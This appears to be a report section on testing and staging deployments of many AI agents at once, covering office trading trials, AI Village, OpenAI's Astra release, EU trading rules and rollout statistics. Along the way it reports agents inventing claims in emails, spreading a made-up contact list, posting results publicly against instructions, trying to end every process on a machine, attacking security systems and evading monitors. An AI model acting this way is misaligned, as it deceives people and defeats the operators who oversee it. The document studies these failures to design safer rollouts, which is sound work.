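Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. The participants had a better chance to notice than most people would, because the survey showed them the results of all four runs. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

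The evidence is weaker than the matching averages suggest. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer the Opus result for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and 17 did. If the same share of all such people, 61 per cent, prefer it, a survey of this size would detect the preference only about one time in six. The fairness average could also hide complaints. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller, complaints from Haiku buyers and Haiku sellers would cancel out.

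A similar doubt applies to Anthropic's finding that the choice of model mattered much more than instructions to bargain hard. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics paid an estimated 56 cents more. But the 95 per cent interval runs from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, which includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus. Participants also chose their own tactics, so those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed from the rest in other ways.

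### What a short interview leaves out

In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's follow-up to Project Deal, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with other models and other instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Project Swap provides better evidence for this because Anthropic chose the instructions for the re-runs itself.

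The sequel also measured how well the agents understood their owners. Each participant ranked ten books, which makes 45 pairs, and the agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of them. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it means the agent got about 27 pairs right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. According to Anthropic, the market fell short of what was possible mostly because agents lacked information about their owners, and much less because they traded badly.

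A simulation can miss this loss if the agent's instructions are also the only record of what its owner wants. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, gives each agent a written persona and goals. In the restaurant market of Bansal and colleagues, a formula determined what each meal was worth to a customer. An agent in either market could not follow its instructions and still buy the wrong thing. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Builders could make this mistake possible in a simulation by giving simulated customers possessions that their agents don't know about, but only if they anticipated the problem.

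With real owners, researchers can also catch some false statements. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, one agent said it had been busy moving into a new home and mentioned a chair with a long story behind it. Anthropic could tell that the agent had made these details up. If the owner were simulated and the persona description didn't include where they lived, the claim about moving would be neither true nor false.

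### Failures that pass between agents

Agents in the office markets could do little except trade. In the laboratory trial by Shapira and colleagues, researchers spent two weeks attacking agents that could send email, install software and rewrite their own instructions. AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, goes further by giving each agent a computer, a Google account, access to the open internet and a place in a shared group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports on 19 models that worked between April and December 2025 on 16 goals, such as raising money for charity and selling merchandise.

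In both trials, agents agreed on a belief without independent evidence for it. An AI Village agent based on OpenAI's o3 imagined a contact list of 93 people for an event. Every other agent came to believe the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours. In the laboratory, two agents correctly rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that the owner's usual account had been stolen. But both checked the claim by asking that same account, so both would have been wrong if it had really been stolen. Each still treated the other's agreement as further support.

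Agents also passed unsafe instructions and useful warnings to each other. After a researcher planted a set of rules that outsiders could edit, the agent that held them shared them with another agent without being asked. In another case, one agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. Stopping agents from talking to each other would prevent both kinds of exchange.

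Some problems came from the shared channel. One agent mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. When a researcher later told that agent and another to keep answering each other, they continued for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost less than a dollar even at $15 per million. The lack of a stopping point matters more than this cost, because the same behavior could be expensive in agents that call paid services or set other agents to work.

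It is less clear whether the agents gained anything by working together. In the few experiments where AI Digest gave one of the Village's goals to a single agent, that agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. The Village also runs only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory, so an agent's habit may come from that copy's history rather than from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded so many interface errors in its memory that it blamed software bugs for its own later misclicks.

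Neither trial gives a failure rate. Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs, and Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples without recording every failed attempt. Such examples can also date quickly. By the end of 2025, newer models in the Village stayed on task and made up less than those of the spring, and AI Digest had removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information.

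The Village has still run long enough to reveal behavior that a two-week trial could not. It has run every weekday since 1 April 2025 and, according to AI Village, now runs for eight hours a day. In the first months, the agents struggled with ordinary teamwork, and AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* mentions duplicate records of the money they had raised. By day 433, in June 2026, the project's timeline describes agents writing poems and crosswords about village life. When one agent stopped partway through a long numbered series, the others decided that its silence was deliberate. Language models write at least some of the timeline's summaries, and AI Digest warns that these may be inaccurate, so researchers would need to check this apparent change in behavior against the logs.

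### Which findings needed people?

Many of the results came from the agents alone, and a simulation could have produced them at lower cost.

| Finding | Where it came from | Could a simulation have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents | Agents, acting on real people's wishes | Yes, though the size of the gap might differ |
| Fairness ratings were the same for both models | People | No |
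| An agent bought a snowboard its owner already had | A gap between the owner and the instructions | Only if builders had hidden the first snowboard |
| Belief in a false contact list spread to every agent | Agents | Yes |
| Planted rules passed from one agent to another | A person planted them, and an agent shared them | The sharing, but perhaps not the trick |
| Some recipients regarded thank-you emails as spam | People | No |

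During two of the Village's projects, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. No human had prompted this, and a sandbox with a fake mail server could have caught it. Only a few dozen messages reached anyone, because the agents had made up the other addresses. Later, when AI Digest asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, they sent thank-you emails. These contained nothing obviously harmful, and the project learned that they were unwelcome only because some recipients objected. It has since told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

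People can also make agents look more capable than they are. The Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park while members of the public could advise them in the chat. After AI Digest closed the chat to humans, the agents sold $200 of merchandise and one gained 98 newsletter subscribers. Tekofsky describes these later results as almost fully autonomous but adds that the customers and readers were often existing followers of the project. An unknown business run by the same agents would not have had that audience.

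Simulations are much better than small trials for comparing many conditions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests nine models in 16 versions of a supply-chain negotiation, 15 times each, for 2,160 negotiations in all. It can therefore separate the effects of a model's general ability, its developer and the wording of its instructions, whereas Project Deal compared two models from one company. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) notes that an experiment that would take months with human negotiators can run in hours with agents.

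Project Deal also lacked a market in which the employees haggled for themselves, so nobody knows whether they would have made more or fewer than 186 deals without agents. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) suggests that the difference could be large. It compares simulated markets with an earlier laboratory experiment in which people traded under almost the same rules. The agents generally participated at higher rates than people, often close to 100 per cent, but concentrated their trade on fewer sellers. An office trial could make the same comparison by randomly assigning some groups of employees to bargain in person and others to send agents.

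Agents may not believe a trial is real even when it runs on the open internet. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 the Village's agents more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation, and Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning referred to the date "in this simulation".

The office markets also lacked outside businesses, which may refuse to deal with agents. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a small trial in which the marketing agency Dentsu let two shopping agents spend real money at large American retailers. The agents placed 22 orders worth $1,845.64. The bank flagged four payments as possible fraud, and Dentsu had to clear them by hand. One retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests to browse its site.

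## How is a staged deployment designed?

A staged deployment begins much like a small live trial, but its operators keep expanding it until the agents are in general use. Most published plans are for single agents. A plan for a population has to cover more, because adding users does not necessarily bring their agents into contact with each other.

### What a stage can widen

Operators can widen six things from one stage to the next:

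- Users: how many people have an agent, and who they are.
- Permissions: what the agent can reach, such as a payment card, a mailbox or a firm's stock records.
- Autonomy: how much the agent does before a person has to approve.
- Running time: how long the agent works before it stops or starts afresh.
- Number of agents: one user may run several, so this can grow faster than the number of users.
- Contact: how often agents message one another, trade with one another or compete for the same goods and services.

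Reid and colleagues define permissions and autonomy separately. An agent that reads a calendar without ever asking first has a lot of autonomy but few permissions. An agent that can move money, but only after a person agrees, has broad permissions but little autonomy. An agent's permissions and autonomy don't have to match what it is able to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that looks after an organisation's data and could complete long jobs alone. A person still approves the consequential ones, because re-running an old job without oversight could corrupt other systems that use the data.

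Readiness scales for agents often cover only these two dimensions. The five levels in *CAGE-1* (2026) run from an agent confined to a sandbox to one that carries out approved workflows under continuous monitoring. A company could move ten thousand agents to the top level without examining how they affect each other. *Soei* (2026), which proposes levels for coding agents, gives a separate level to agents that build on each other's work and requires a traceable record of every hand-off between them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises that interactions between agents can produce unforeseen behaviour, but it bases its release criteria on autonomy, the sensitivity of the field and the agent's capabilities, and does not include contact between agents.

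A staged deployment that expands only by adding users may produce very little contact between agents until its late stages. Suppose a shop with a million customers gives a purchasing agent to 1,000 of them, then 10,000, then 100,000, and each discounted item attracts ten other interested customers. The chance that at least one of those ten also has an agent is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent, in the first stage, 10 per cent in the second and 65 per cent in the third. If the agents can use only ordinary websites, contact with sellers' agents stays at zero. The shop could produce far more contact with far fewer users by giving agents to most of its customers and sellers in one town.

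### What goes into the plan

A stage gate needs a rule for unclear results as well as for good and bad ones. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a software release gate with three outcomes. The gate releases the new version if its tests pass and cover at least a preset share of what the agent does. It blocks the version if the tests fail. If the results are inconclusive or the tests cover too little, a person decides.

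For a population, the gate should also include measures of the group. A purchasing agent's record might show how many orders matched the customer's request. Group measures would include the share of sales that go to the largest sellers, the spread of prices for the same item, the load agents put on sellers' sites, and how customers without agents fare. If real agents favour the first offer, as the agents in Bansal and colleagues' study did, only the group measures would show it.

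A stopping rule applies while a stage is running. It should need less evidence than a gate, because a mistaken pause may lose a day's trade but a mistaken decision to continue can lose much more. One unauthorised payment, or a sudden doubling of sellers' response times, might be enough to pause. The pause also has to take effect quickly. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI built a control that stops further output from the models in its research work within 35 seconds of an order. That alone would not stop a program that an agent had already started. In Anthropic's queue experiment, such programs sent 30 requests a second, so one of them could send about 1,050 more in 35 seconds and continue afterwards.

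The length of a stage depends on how long problems take to appear. If customers have 30 days to return goods, a stage that collects all its purchases in two days still has to run for more than a month. A group may also take weeks to settle as sellers change their prices in response to the agents. Some pressures, such as the Christmas rush, come only once a year.

Rollback requires an earlier version that still works and a team that has practised returning to it. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026), a company blog post about its own hosting service, warns that the service sends users to the latest version by default. A team that doesn't pin the version can therefore test one and release another. Microsoft advises teams to treat each region as a separate release and to rely on a recovery plan only after practising it. *Soei* also proposes automatically demoting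 an agent when its measures cross a threshold, for example after a model upgrade, so that nobody has to argue for the demotion.

### How much does a clean record prove?

A serious failure may be so rare that a stage ends without one. If each session has a probability *p* of such a failure, the chance of none in *n* independent sessions is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions falls to 5 per cent. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If 3,000 sessions pass without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. At a million sessions a day, that is consistent with up to about 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to 10 failures a day would take about 300,000 sessions without a failure.

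These numbers assume independent sessions, but sessions that share a seller, a market or a faulty message can fail together. If they come in groups of *m*, the earlier formula for correlated test runs applies within each group, and the effective number is roughly

*n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 100 sessions, a sample of 3,000 sessions provides as much information as about 275 independent ones (3,000/10.9). The bound therefore rises to about 1.1 per cent.

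| How the 3,000 sessions relate | Effective number | Upper bound | Failures a day at a million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Groups of 10, correlation 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 1,900 |
| Groups of 100, correlation 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| Groups of 100 that always fail together | 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |

The correction is approximate. Operators also cannot estimate the correlation from a record with no failures, so they have to take it from a sandbox or an earlier stage, or assume a cautious value. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, they would need about 32,700 sessions without a failure to get back to a bound of 1 in 1,000. Using many small groups would require fewer sessions, but the groups might be too small to show how a large group behaves.

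The bound also covers only the failures that operators notice. If monitoring catches half of all failures and operators detect none in 3,000 independent sessions, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 1 in 500.

If an agent must have a perfect record to pass a stage, a good agent can be turned away. Suppose the limit is 1 serious failure in 1,000 sessions and the stage has 3,000 independent sessions. At 95 per cent confidence, no failures show that the agent is within the limit, seven or more show that it exceeds the limit, and one to six are inconclusive. An agent that fails once in 3,000 sessions on average is well within the limit but would pass only 37 per cent of the time. If the operators allow up to two failures, they need about 6,300 sessions for the same confidence, but this agent's chance of passing rises to 65 per cent. They have to choose the number of sessions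 beforehand, because stopping whenever the record looks good would pass too many agents that exceed the limit.

### A plan for purchasing agents

The plan below has five stages. A serious failure is a payment the customer did not authorise or a leak of payment details. The numbers are illustrative, and a real operator would set them according to what customers and sellers could afford to lose.

| Stage | What it widens | Gate to the next stage |
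|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | 3,000 customers across the country get an agent that suggests purchases, and they approve each one | Customers accept 95 per cent of suggestions unchanged; staff have stopped every agent in a drill |
| 2. Small purchases | The same agents spend up to $50 an order without approval | No serious failure in 33,000 purchases; refunds work in a drill |
| 3. Contact | Most customers and sellers in four towns get agents, which can message one another | Prices, sellers' shares of sales and service to customers without agents stay within preset ranges for eight weeks |
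| 4. Time and load | The agents in these towns run day and night; operators double the traffic for a day | Group measures are no longer drifting; sellers cope when half the agents withdraw for a day |
| 5. Wider release | Other regions join one at a time | Before each new region, all earlier measures are within range and people could take over the agents' orders |

The stage 2 sample of 33,000 purchases is large enough to account for a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 100 purchases. A group might be the purchases from one seller in one week.

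Stage 3 adds contact between agents before they spread across the country. If prices jump, the operators know that the spending limit and the model haven't changed, which narrows the search for a cause. They also have only four towns to repair. However, some effects may need two changes at once, such as contact between agents and running all night, and these effects could first appear in stage 4.

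Four towns are too few to rule out a rare collapse. Even if none of them collapsed, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the chance of collapse in a similar town would be 53 per cent. The gate therefore uses prices and sales, which change gradually and can give warning. The towns may also fail to predict the rest of the country, because even a well-run partial rollout may not show what happens when everyone has an agent.

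### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI released one of its models, paused it and then brought it back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an internal model built to work on a problem for very long periods. Staff used it under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. In one case it had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but it posted them on a public website.

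OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions as they worked, so it trained the model to remember them better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

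The company then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI says the ones they missed were all low severity. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

The earlier tests probably missed these failures partly because they were too short. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of an unwanted action in each hour, one will occur in about 1 in 1,000 one-hour tests, but in about 10 per cent of 100-hour tasks. OpenAI says that its new tests reflected real use better and that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behaviour in practice.

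The account comes from OpenAI itself and doesn't include the number of users, sessions or failures. The replay was also a fairly easy test, since it used incidents that had prompted the new safeguards. OpenAI notes that a replayed model may not attempt the same action again, so a run without an incident could mean that the safeguards worked or that the model never tried the action. Incidents that the safeguards' builders had not seen would have been a better test.

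Most of the account concerns single agents, but a minor failure by one agent can matter more in a group. In one low-severity case, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, though the command timed out. If several agents had shared that machine and those permissions, the command could have stopped the others' work too.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of what the model could do, and most of the delay came before the public release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

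OpenAI also applied stages to training. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller runs provided evidence about the models' behaviour. The large run restarted on 28 August.

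OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It would give access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, followed by paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days".

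OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. *Path to Astra* describes another test, which gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. The post does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on Astra's rate of such attempts. For comparison, if a failure never occurred in 54,000 independent tasks, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 18,000.

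Monitoring continues after release, but it may miss things. The *Safety overview* reports that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers ask it to, and that it is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When the monitor intervenes, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action, but a task running through the developers' interface stops. An agent could therefore stop halfway through a deal with another agent, so a plan for a population should specify what happens to the other agent.

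Compared with the long-running model, Astra reached outside users in quick steps, which mainly expanded who could use it and for what. *Path to Astra* gives no measured condition for moving from the testers to Daybreak Blue, and none of the steps it describes depends on how many agents are running or what they do to each other. A few days between groups is enough to catch a fault that appears in ordinary sessions, but probably not one that builds up as businesses adapt.

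Astra's running time increased later, through a new product. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added a section to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. A developer that treats each product launch as separate could therefore expand an important aspect of a deployment, such as running time, without thinking of it as a new stage.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided its safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. IT之家 reports that models in training now have no access to the live internet, while staff who use a model internally can let it reach more of the internet and the company's chat, code and systems. Moving from training to internal use therefore widens several permissions at once, which would make it harder to tell which one was responsible if something went wrong soon afterwards.

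### Rules for trading algorithms

European regulators have dealt with a similar problem in financial markets, where one firm's program trades with others from its first order. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) has applied to investment firms since January 2018. Under Article 5, a firm must set out its testing methods before it deploys an algorithm or substantially updates one, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the step. Article 7 requires a test environment separate from live trading. Under Article 8, the firm must set limits before deployment on

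- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades,
- the price, value and number of its orders,
- the positions it may build up, and
- the number of trading venues it sends orders to.

The full text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), says in its introduction that these limits should be cautious and that the firm should watch the algorithm more closely at first. This applies even if the algorithm has already worked on another venue. Under later articles, a strategy that has executed a preset number of times must shut off until a designated person switches it back on, and monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

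These articles appear unchanged, although the evidence is incomplete. Better Regulation's *Article 7 Testing environments*, a legal database entry, lists no known changes to the version that took effect in January 2018. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing for supervisors that complements the existing requirements (ESMA, 2026). CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary, notes that the rules do not specifically mention AI, though ESMA wants firms to consider it in their annual reviews. Firms must also retest after any change that may alter an algorithm's behaviour.

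That requirement would matter for AI agents because their models change often. OpenAI released another version of Astra less than eleven weeks after the first, while the purchasing plan above could take a year. The plan's operators would need a rule for new models, such as sending each one back to stage 2 and then to a single town, rather than starting again or continuing as if nothing had changed.

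The four limits in Article 8 would adapt easily to purchasing agents, as caps on product types, order values, total spending and marketplaces. The article requires a cautious start but sets no condition for raising the limits, so it lacks a stage gate. Each firm also tests its own algorithms, usually without those of its competitors. A firm can check whether its algorithms keep working in a simulated crisis, but it will struggle to reproduce an event like the 2010 Flash Crash, in which many automated traders reacted to one another.

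The annual stress test has a similar limit. Firms must show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Agents that retry 30 times a second, as Anthropic's did, could exceed that margin almost at once, although it is sensible when traffic grows slowly.

### When rollback stops working

Under Article 12 of the EU rules, a trading firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. It cannot cancel a completed trade in this way, because another party already owns what it sold. Similarly, operators can withdraw agents that trade goods or information, but other people keep what they received from those agents.

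The result that OpenAI's long-running model posted in public is a small example. It was a faster way to train a small language model, relevant to a public contest. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but several contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of these entries while the firm Prime Intellect was testing the model. OpenAI's rollback therefore had no effect on what another company's agent had learned. This information was useful, but a false claim about a seller could spread in the same way.

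Rollback can also do harm if people have come to rely on the agents. Suppose a supplier receives 2,000 orders a day and each clerk can process 40, so it employs 50 clerks. Once agents send 80 per cent of the orders in a form that needs no clerk, the supplier keeps only ten clerks. If the agents then disappear overnight and customers order by phone again, ten clerks can process 400 orders a day and the backlog grows by 1,600 a day. If the supplier hired five clerks a week, it would take eight weeks to stop the backlog from growing.

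The trading rules cover some of this. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and it needs another way to manage its outstanding orders and positions. For purchasing agents, operators could withdraw new permissions first, let agents finish the deals they have begun, and reduce their number over several weeks. An agent that is leaking payment details has to stop at once, so the plan also needs a fast shutdown option and an estimate of the damage a fast shutdown would cause.

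The easiest protection is probably to measure dependence at every gate. In the example, the supplier could handle the loss of all its agents' orders at the start, but only a small part of them later. If each gate requires sellers to have enough staff or spare capacity for a sudden withdrawal, the operators will see rollback becoming harder before they need to roll back. Sellers may resist, because keeping idle clerks removes much of the saving that agents offer.

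### Pressure to pass a gate

When a model fails a gate, the developer's income is delayed, and the delay costs more as customers wait and rivals release their own products. Some companies still stop. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, partly because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The timing does not show that OpenAI lowered its standard, but outsiders would need to see the release condition and both versions' results to rule that out.

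Repeated attempts can weaken a gate even if nobody changes the standard. Suppose a gate requires 3,000 sessions without a failure. An agent that fails in 1 of every 1,000 sessions has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If its developers make ten versions that are no safer and test each on new sessions, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. They can correct for this by allowing a 2.5 per cent chance of a false pass on the first attempt and halving that chance on each later attempt, which keeps the total below 5 per cent. The first attempt then needs about 3,700 clean sessions and the second about 4,400.

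Pressure can most easily influence decisions about inconclusive results, because *AgentAssay*'s gate passes them to a person who may also have a launch date to meet. For a population, the safer default is to stay at the current stage and collect more evidence. Anyone who overrides this default should have to record the reason.

Who that person works for also matters. The EU trading rules define an independent risk function as one that does not answer to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Outside assessors can make it harder to hide a weak result, but they can keep a gate closed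 only if they have authority to delay a release.

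## Can a partial rollout predict full deployment?

A partial rollout can predict full deployment if the effects of agents change smoothly as more people get them, and if operators test large enough shares of the population to measure that change. The prediction fails if behaviour shifts abruptly at a share nobody has tested. Even when effects change smoothly, the usual comparison between participants who have an agent and those who don't can give the wrong answer.

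### Why comparing participants misleads

Suppose buyers and sellers in a market meet at random, and some deals fail because the wrong item arrives or a payment goes to the wrong place.

| Who has an agent | Failures per 100 deals |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 10 |
| One side | 8 |
| Both sides | 22 |

Suppose 10 of every 100 deals between two people fail. When one side uses an agent, 8 fail, because the agent catches some of the mistakes that people make. When both sides use agents, 22 fail, because two agents often misunderstand each other. If a random 5 per cent of people get agents, 95 per cent of their deals are with people who have none, so their failure rate is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 22 = 8.7 per 100 deals. For everyone else it is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9. The trial would seem to show that agents prevent 1.2 failures per 100 deals, but giving everyone an agent would raise failures from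 10 to 22 per 100.

That rise of 12 is the total effect, the difference in average outcome between full deployment and no deployment. For *n* people it is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*Yᵢ*(everyone has an agent) − *Yᵢ*(no one has an agent)],

where *Yᵢ* is the outcome for person *i*. The trial gets it wrong because of interference: one person's outcome depends on whether others have agents. People without agents are no longer an unaffected comparison group, since some of them now deal with other people's agents. And the agents' owners rarely meet each other, so the trial contains few of the deals that go badly.

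Giving agents to a larger share of people in a trial changes the estimate, but it still doesn't give the effect of full deployment. When half the people have agents, the failure rates are 15 with an agent and 9 without, a difference of 6. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) explains that such a trial estimates the average effect at the share of people it treats, which here is half.

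Interference can also make agents look beneficial in a partial rollout when full deployment would bring no benefit. Suppose 1,000 shoppers want 100 discounted items, and the 100 shoppers with agents are twice as likely to get one. About 18 per cent of them succeed, compared with 9 per cent of the others. If everyone had an agent, there would still be only 100 items, so the number of successful shoppers wouldn't change.

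### How a small share thins out contact

If *k* of *n* people have agents, there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs in which both have one, out of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs in all. Dividing one by the other gives

(*k*/*n*) × (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1),

which is very close to *p*² in a large population, where *p* = *k*/*n* is the share with agents. A 5 per cent rollout therefore produces 0.05² = 1/400 of the encounters between agents that full deployment would. Encounters among three agents are rarer still, at *p*³, or 1 in 8,000.

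In a market with a million deals a day, a 5 per cent rollout gives 2,500 deals with an agent on both sides, 95,000 with an agent on one side and 902,500 with none. One day's 2,500 two-agent deals are enough to measure a failure rate of 22 per cent to within about 1.6 points. Operators who can tell which deals had two agents should look at those deals separately before trying anything more complicated.

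Sorting the deals doesn't always work, because the other side's agent may not identify itself and some effects don't come from the deal itself. If agents push up prices or overload a payment service, everyone's deals get worse, including those between two people. The records of agent-to-agent deals won't show how much these effects would grow at full deployment.

The *p*² rule also assumes that people meet at random, but early users often know each other or shop in the same places. If 5 per cent of people have agents and half of their deals are with one another, 1 deal in 40 has an agent on both sides, ten times the share that random meetings would produce.

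### Extrapolating from several stages

Operators can also measure the average outcome for the whole population at several stages and extrapolate to full deployment. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, showed when this gives the right answer on average, even if nobody knows who affects whom. As an example, they say LinkedIn might widen an experiment from 1 to 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of users over five days.

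The software gives every person a random number between 0 and 1. A person gets an agent once the rollout share reaches their number, so the people with agents at each stage are a random sample of the population, and nobody loses an agent between stages.

In the example market, a deal has no agent with probability (1 − *p*)², one agent with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and two with probability *p*². The average number of failures per 100 deals is therefore

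*F*(*p*) = 10(1 − *p*)² + 8 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 22*p*² = 10 − 4*p* + 16*p*².

This gives 10 failures with no agents, 9.84 at 5 per cent, 9.76 at 10 per cent and 22 at full deployment. Failures fall until 12.5 per cent of people have agents, then rise, returning to 10 at 25 per cent.

The highest power of *p* is 2 because outcomes here depend on at most two people at a time. In general, all *s* members of a group have agents with probability *pˢ*, so if the largest interacting group has *β* members, *F* is a polynomial of degree *β*. In Cortez and colleagues' example of an online room for up to five people, *β* would be 5. Determining a polynomial of degree *β* takes *β* + 1 readings, including one before the rollout starts.

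Each reading gets a weight that depends only on the shares tested. For a reading at share *xₜ*, the weight is the product of (1 − *xₛ*)/(*xₜ* − *xₛ*) over all the other readings *xₛ*. With readings at 0, 5 and 10 per cent, the weight of the middle one is 20 × (−18) = −360, and the forecast for full deployment is

171 × 10 − 360 × 9.84 + 190 × 9.76 = 22.

The forecast is exactly right only because the readings are exact. If the middle reading is 0.1 too high, the forecast falls by 36 to −14 failures per 100 deals, which is impossible. If it is 0.1 too low, the forecast rises to 58. With readings at 0, 25 and 50 per cent, the weights are 3, −8 and 6, and the same error moves the forecast by only 0.8.

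The weights determine how much data a forecast needs. For a 95 per cent margin of error of 2 failures per 100 deals, readings at 0, 5 and 10 per cent would each need about 170 million independent deals, while readings at 0, 25 and 50 per cent would each need about 100,000. Recording more deals would reduce sampling error, but it wouldn't correct the error from an outside event, such as a public holiday that changed the middle reading by 0.1.

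The forecast becomes much less precise when outcomes depend on the combined effects of larger groups. Cortez and colleagues found that for evenly spaced stages up to a share *p*, its variance grows roughly as (*β*/*p*)^(2*β*), where *β* is the size of the largest group whose combined effect matters. For a rollout that stops at 10 per cent, that factor is 100 when people affect outcomes one at a time, 160,000 when pairs matter, and 729 million when groups of three do.

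Operators rarely know the right degree for the polynomial. Cortez and colleagues recommend erring on the low side, because a high degree magnifies noise. In the example market, however, a straight line through the readings at 0 and 10 per cent predicts 7.6 failures at full deployment, a fall of 2.4 when the true change is a rise of 12. A quadratic curve can also be badly wrong. If groups of three agents added another 20*p*³ failures, they would add only 0.02 at the 10 per cent stage, but the true figure at full deployment would be 42 and the quadratic forecast about 25.

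Forecasting one doubling at a time is much safer. Readings at 0, 5 and 10 per cent predict the result at 20 per cent with weights of 3, −8 and 6, the same weights used to predict full deployment from 0, 25 and 50 per cent. Operators can write down the forecast, open the next stage if the gate criteria are met, and then check the forecast against the result. If the forecast for 20 per cent is wrong, they learn that the assumed curve has the wrong shape before most of the population has agents. However, they get no usable forecast of full deployment until about half the population has agents.

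### Using changes over time

The polynomial method reduces each stage to one average and treats the network of contacts as fixed. *Higher-Order Causal Message Passing for Experimentation with Complex Interference* (Bayati, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also uses what happens between measurements. When a stage opens, its effects take time to pass from person to person, and how they spread contains information about interference.

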